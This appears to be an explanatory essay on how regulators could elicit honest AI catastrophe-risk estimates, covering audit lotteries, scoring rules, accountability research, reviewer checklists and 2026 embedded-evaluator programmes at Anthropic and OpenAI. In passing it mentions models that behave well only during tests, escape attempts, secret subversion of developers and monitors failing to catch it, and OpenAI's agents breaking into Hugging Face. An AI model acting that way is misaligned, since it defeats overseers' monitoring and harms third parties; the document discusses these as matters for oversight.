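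Naming the judges in advance would stop a later government from choosing people who already agree with it. The judges could write down their own estimates at the start, which would show how far they moved afterwards. But the reporter would then know whose views she had to predict. If all the judges had publicly put the risk at 1%, she would report something close to 1%, and the regulator would learn only what the judges already thought. Drawing the panel by lot from a large pool makes the judges harder to lobby, but it doesn't change the reporter's incentive, because she then predicts the average of the pool.

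### Investigating a random sample

Thorough investigations are expensive, so a regulator with many reports should investigate a few of them thoroughly. With 100 reports and $10 million, she could spend $100,000 on each or $2 million on each of five. If she draws the five by lot after all the reports are in and multiplies the payments by 20, every reporter faces the same expected penalty as if she had checked everyone. The panel is much more likely to find hidden evidence in a $2 million investigation. If $100,000 gives a 10% chance of finding the worrying test result and $2 million gives a 90% chance, the executive's best report rises from 1.4% to 4.6%.

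As with any proper score, the chance of a check must not depend on the outcome, but in practice regulators are more likely to investigate after an accident. Suppose people would survive the catastrophe, the reporter gives it a 10% chance, and she expects J to be 18% after a disaster and 8% otherwise. If checks are random, her best report is 9%. If the regulator investigates every disaster but only one in 20 quiet cases, her best report rises to about 15%, because a check would now most likely follow a disaster. The regulator can correct this by paying 20 times as much in the quiet cases it investigates.

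She also mustn't choose the most alarming reports. If being checked usually costs developers money, they will report low figures to avoid it, and if it usually pays, they will report high ones. Hanson has suggested a similar lottery for science, in which historians would study a small random share of papers in depth about 30 years after publication and decide how much credit each one deserved. In the meantime, people could bet on the historians' verdict.

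### Who picks and pays the panel

Whoever picks the panel strongly influences J, and every reporter will adjust to that choice. A panel that developers paid for would tend to expect low risks. A government that had approved the models would also have reason to want a low figure, while one that had just replaced it might prefer a high one, as the new administration might have in 1977. In one arrangement, which borrows from commercial arbitration, developers and their critics would each nominate half of a pool, a lottery would choose the panel from it, and either side could reject a few names. Developers would pay a levy in advance to an independent trustee, so that none of them could withhold the money after an unwelcome finding.

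The panel members also need an incentive, but nobody can check their answer. Fischhoff pointed out in 1975 that nobody can disprove a claim that the chance of a thermonuclear war in the 1960s was zero, 7% or 98.6%. Only an estimate of 100% can be ruled out, because no such war happened. A second panel could review the first, but then the first panel would do best by predicting the second panel's answer. A flat fee at least gives the members no reason to prefer a particular figure.

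Karger and colleagues would trust scores based on other people's judgments only where those scores also help reduce noise and bias or predict things that people can check. A regulator could apply that test to judges before appointing them. She could give candidates old files, with the outcomes removed, about ordinary hazards such as the failure of a type of pump, where engineers have enough records to know the true frequency. After rejecting those whose estimates were far off, she could give the rest a second set of files with the outcomes included to see how much their estimates moved. Good results would show that a judge can read evidence about pumps, but the regulator would still have to assume that the judge can read evidence about extinction equally well.

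## Judging how an estimate was made

When a developer submits a risk report, a regulator can ask it to explain its estimate and judge the explanation then, without waiting years for a panel's verdict on the report. Psychologists call this process accountability, in which people have to justify how they reached a judgment, whereas under outcome accountability they answer only for how it turned out.

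Process accountability suits forecasts of extinction because a reviewer can finish the review within months, and her verdict doesn't depend on whether the catastrophe happens. Hindsight and outcome bias can't affect her, since nobody knows the outcome yet.

The penalty for hiding an estimate also comes before a catastrophe, while money still matters to the company. Suppose a regulator inspects the records behind every report within a year, has a 20% chance of finding an estimate that the company hid, and fines the company $10 million if she finds one. Hiding the estimate then has an expected cost of $2 million, whether the company thinks extinction has a 1% chance or a 60% chance. But the fine applies only when the report differs from the records, so it misses a company whose staff never wrote down what they believed, and it doesn't penalize or correct sincere mistakes.

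### What the experiments found

Much of the evidence for process accountability, which means judging people on how they made a decision instead of on its results, comes from short laboratory experiments. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared ways to stop people from putting more money into a failing project and found that process accountability was one of the most effective. The finding may not be reliable. A later team copied the materials and procedure as closely as it could and found no effect of either process or outcome accountability. It found no effect in a second attempt either, with more people and a stronger version of the treatment.

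In 1996 Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates asked people to judge the attitudes of others. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that participants who had to answer for their procedure gave better-calibrated probabilities than those who had to answer for their results. One explanation is that people who can defend their method feel less stress, because they have less to fear from bad luck. Another is that a demand for accuracy gives no guidance on how to achieve it, which Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter.

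The benefit of process accountability, or having to explain how a judgment was made, depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made judgments from several clues. Process accountability consistently helped when each clue added to or subtracted from the answer, as an extra bedroom adds to the price of a house, but it gave no such advantage when the meaning of one clue depended on the others. It made people better at analysing clues one by one, but it didn't change how they compared a whole case with cases they remembered. The risk from an AI model depends heavily on combinations, such as a dangerous skill together with a weak safeguard, and forecasters have no remembered extinction to compare it with.

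Another study, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, found no benefit.

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability in 1999 and concluded that accountability makes people think harder only under particular conditions. People must learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they don't know. If they already know what the audience thinks, they can save effort by agreeing with it. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about accuracy and reasoning than about any particular answer. Tetlock told Beck (2017) that accountability almost always changes how people decide, though not always for the better.

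An AI developer meets few of these conditions. Its executives have usually formed an opinion about their product long before they write a risk report, and they know what investors want to hear. The subject is also poorly suited to accountability. In the experiments for *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a doctoral dissertation that Tetlock supervised, accountability generally did not improve judgments on politically charged tasks or tasks where chance played a large part, and sometimes made them worse.

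### A ten-month forecasting tournament

A longer test came from a tournament that the research agency of the American intelligence services ran from August 2014 to June 2015. The test's 1,850 participants could each forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Researchers told some that only accuracy would count, others that only their forecasting process would count, and the rest that both would count equally.

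Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy over the previous three years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from trained forecasters who rated the written explanations without seeing the forecast or its author. In the table comparing the groups, the Brier penalty runs from 0 to 2 because the researchers added the squared errors for "yes" and "no".

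| What counted | Penalty on the group's average forecast | Readings of an explanation that led the reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both equally | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

The people held accountable for accuracy did best, and their lead over the process group grew during the tournament. They received scores about three times a month, so they could drop methods that weren't working, whereas the process group had a reason to stick to the guidelines. Individuals differed less than the group averages did.

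The process group wrote more persuasive explanations. Readers who changed their forecasts after reading an explanation improved them 85% of the time, and this rate did not clearly differ between the groups that wrote the explanations.

Forecasts of extinction can't be scored by outcomes, so a regulator has to choose between holding forecasters accountable for their process and not holding them accountable at all. The tournament provides only weak evidence on that choice. Forecasters who weren't held accountable had a penalty of 0.41, well above the process group's 0.33, but the researchers had recruited them differently and hadn't trained them. The organisers could also use three years of results to decide which habits to reward. No such results exist for forecasts of extinction, so a regulator must decide by argument what counts as good reasoning.

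### What a reviewer can check

A reviewer can find faults in an estimate without knowing the right answer. She could check six things:

- **The causal model.** The developer should set out each route to the catastrophe, with a probability for every step.
- **Evidence and base rates.** Each probability should rest on tests, incidents or the frequency of similar events, and there should be enough of them to support it.
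- **Internal consistency.** Figures for different periods, or for the parts and the whole, should agree.
- **Sensitivity.** The developer should show how far the total moves when an assumption changes.
- **Recorded dissent.** Staff who disagree should be able to put their own figures on file.
- **Internal forecasts and spending.** The published figure should match the one that the company uses for its own plans.

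Simple arithmetic can show that there is too little evidence for an estimate. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests in which a model could try to escape, and it never tries. A model that tried 0.3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing all 1,000, so the tests can't rule out rates much below that. By the same reasoning, to support a claim that the rate is at most one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million tests without an escape attempt, plus a reason to think the model behaves the same when nobody is testing it.

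Sensitivity to assumptions matters most when a developer multiplies small probabilities together. Suppose a developer argues that a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail, each with a 10% chance of failing, and that the risk is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. This calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If there is also a 2% chance that a single cause defeats all three, such as a model that recognises tests and behaves well only during them, the risk is about 2.1%, and almost all of it comes from a cause the first calculation left out.

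Dissent can change an estimate as much as a missing assumption can. If nine employees put a risk at 0.1% and a tenth puts it at 10%, the median is 0.1% but the average is 1.1%. A reviewer who had asked for dissenting figures at NASA before the 1986 Challenger disaster could have found the thousandfold gap between the engineers' and managers' estimates. Reviewers should collect the figures separately, before people have to defend them in a meeting. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment that simulated a meeting about advertising copy. The experiment addressed the concern that managers who must justify themselves favour the style of decision that their own part of the company prefers, which can make agreement harder. Safety staff and sales staff could divide in the same way.

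A reviewer can roughly check whether a developer believes its own risk estimate by looking at what it spends on safety. Suppose a developer reports that without safeguards the chance of a $1 trillion disaster would be 0.001% a year, and it spends $200 million a year on a safeguard that it expects to halve that chance. By its own figures, the safeguard prevents an average of $5 million of damage a year. The spending would break even only if the risk without safeguards were 0.04% a year, forty times the reported figure. The company may have other reasons to spend the money, such as reassuring customers, but the reviewer can ask what they are.

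### A yearly figure that contradicts a ten-year figure

Suppose a developer's report gives the risk of catastrophe as 0.1% a year in one chapter and 0.1% over ten years in another. If the yearly risk stays the same, the ten-year risk is

1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1.0%

This is ten times the figure in the other chapter. Working backwards, 0.1% over ten years means only about 0.01% a year.

The developer might reply that all the risk is in the first year, because better safeguards will remove it after that. That would reconcile the two figures, but the reviewer could ask why the risk should drop to zero and whether the company's plans assume that it will. The contradiction does not prove dishonesty, because people often give much the same probability for periods of very different length.

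It also does not show which figure is wrong. The developer can raise the ten-year figure to 1% or cut the yearly one to 0.01%, and a company with a product to sell will prefer the cut. The reviewer should therefore ask which figure the staff estimated first. If they began with 0.1% a year, the developer needs evidence before it can cut that figure to 0.01%.

A regulator could also charge for the contradiction at once. The yearly figure implies a 1.0% chance of a catastrophe within ten years, so the developer has in effect reported two probabilities, a and b, for the same event. If she scored both with the Brier rule, the total penalty would be

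(x − a)² + (x − b)² = 2(x − m)² + (a − b)²/2

Here m is the average of a and b, and x is 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't. The last term is the cost of contradicting oneself. It doesn't depend on x, so the regulator can collect it today, even for extinction. With a at 0.1% and b at 1.0%, it comes to about $40 for every $1 million by which the penalty is multiplied, which is so little that a fixed fine would work better.

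Once the developer's figures agree with each other, this check cannot show whether they are accurate. A developer could pass it by estimating the risk at 0.001% a year and 0.01% over ten years, or at 5% a year and about 40% over ten years.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Most of these checks require access to a company's private records. In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that outside evaluators would work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised the same. Later that month President Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the accord is voluntary and encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Illinois has an audit law, but the evaluators now working at Anthropic and OpenAI are there because the companies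 invited them.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will test models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says it can't release all the relevant information because some would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions.

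OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, which it lists in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and the monitoring of models |
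| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training |

The projects are short. Apollo will have six people there for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI intends the assessments to complement its safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, so it gives a reviewer something close to the causal model on her list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes four claims that Apollo will assess:

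1. Training did not reward models for subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during use inside the company.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

A reviewer can ask how the claims depend on one another. If the last claim is false and monitors can't detect the reasoning behind subversion, they may also have missed attempts inside the company, which would weaken the third claim. But the claims have no probabilities attached, so she can't check whether they are numerically consistent, as she could with a yearly and a ten-year estimate.

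NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mowshowitz both point out that OpenAI also gives assessors less access than Altman promised. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for such work exist yet.

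These limits matter most for dissent, because the person whose estimate a company left out may well be someone it would not choose for an interview. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Employees may hesitate to talk at all. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and CNBC reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this.

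Reviewers need time as well as access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July 2026, METR and another nonprofit sent researchers to investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had six days on site and so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. One researcher said the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident.

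### Ritual reviews and dependent reviewers

Critics of process accountability expect it to turn into ritual. They expect employees to learn which procedures their superiors approve of, follow them, and cite them in their defense when something goes wrong. Patil and colleagues note that most laboratory experiments avoided this problem artificially, because participants didn't know what the researchers would count as good reasoning and had to prepare for any objection. A developer with a published checklist, by contrast, knows what to prepare for. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes a similar problem in American intelligence. Politicians blame the agencies for both missed threats and false alarms, which rewards symbolic changes over real reform.

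A regulator can recover some of the laboratory's advantage by publishing the broad checks but withholding the detailed questions and the reviewers' opinions until the developer has submitted its reasoning. She can also change the questions every year. Tetlock and Mellers would add measures of accuracy that both political sides trust. Those measures can't score forecasts of extinction, but they can score forecasts about the steps in a causal model that resolve within a year or two, such as whether a safeguard will survive an outside attack. In the tournament, people held accountable for both accuracy and process were nearly as accurate as those held accountable for accuracy alone, and nearly as persuasive as those held accountable for process alone.

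Reviewers may also depend on the company they review. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, says that evaluators should have full editorial control, no other significant business with the developer and no payment that depends on their findings. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly and already ran a joint business group with it. That arrangement appears to fall short of the condition on other business. Anthropic is also discussing pilots in which nonprofits would use their own money.

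Control over what evaluators could publish was still in dispute in October. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought strict control, though Anthropic's position with some evaluators seems to have softened within days. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it removes confidential information and lets evaluators disclose any major redactions.

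A disclosed redaction is better than a secret one, but it can still hide an important number. If the developer withholds a test result, readers can't tell whether it would have raised the estimate twofold or a hundredfold. The regulator could require the developer to show a government official the full text. Several evaluators with different funders would also help, provided they publish their disagreements, as the open letter recommends.

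The hardest objection to answer is that people who follow every rule can still produce a wrong number, as the Shuttle's managers may have done. A developer could pass every check on the list with an estimate of 0.01% when the true risk is 5%, because neither it nor its reviewers had thought of one route to disaster. Passing the review might do harm if the public took it as proof of safety.

Process accountability can't remove that error, but it can make the estimate easier to challenge. If the developer publishes its reasoning, a critic who distrusts one step can change it and recalculate. In the example of the three safeguards, a critic who thinks a single cause has a 10% chance of defeating them all, instead of 2%, gets a risk of about 10%. She and the developer can then argue about that cause and look for relevant tests.
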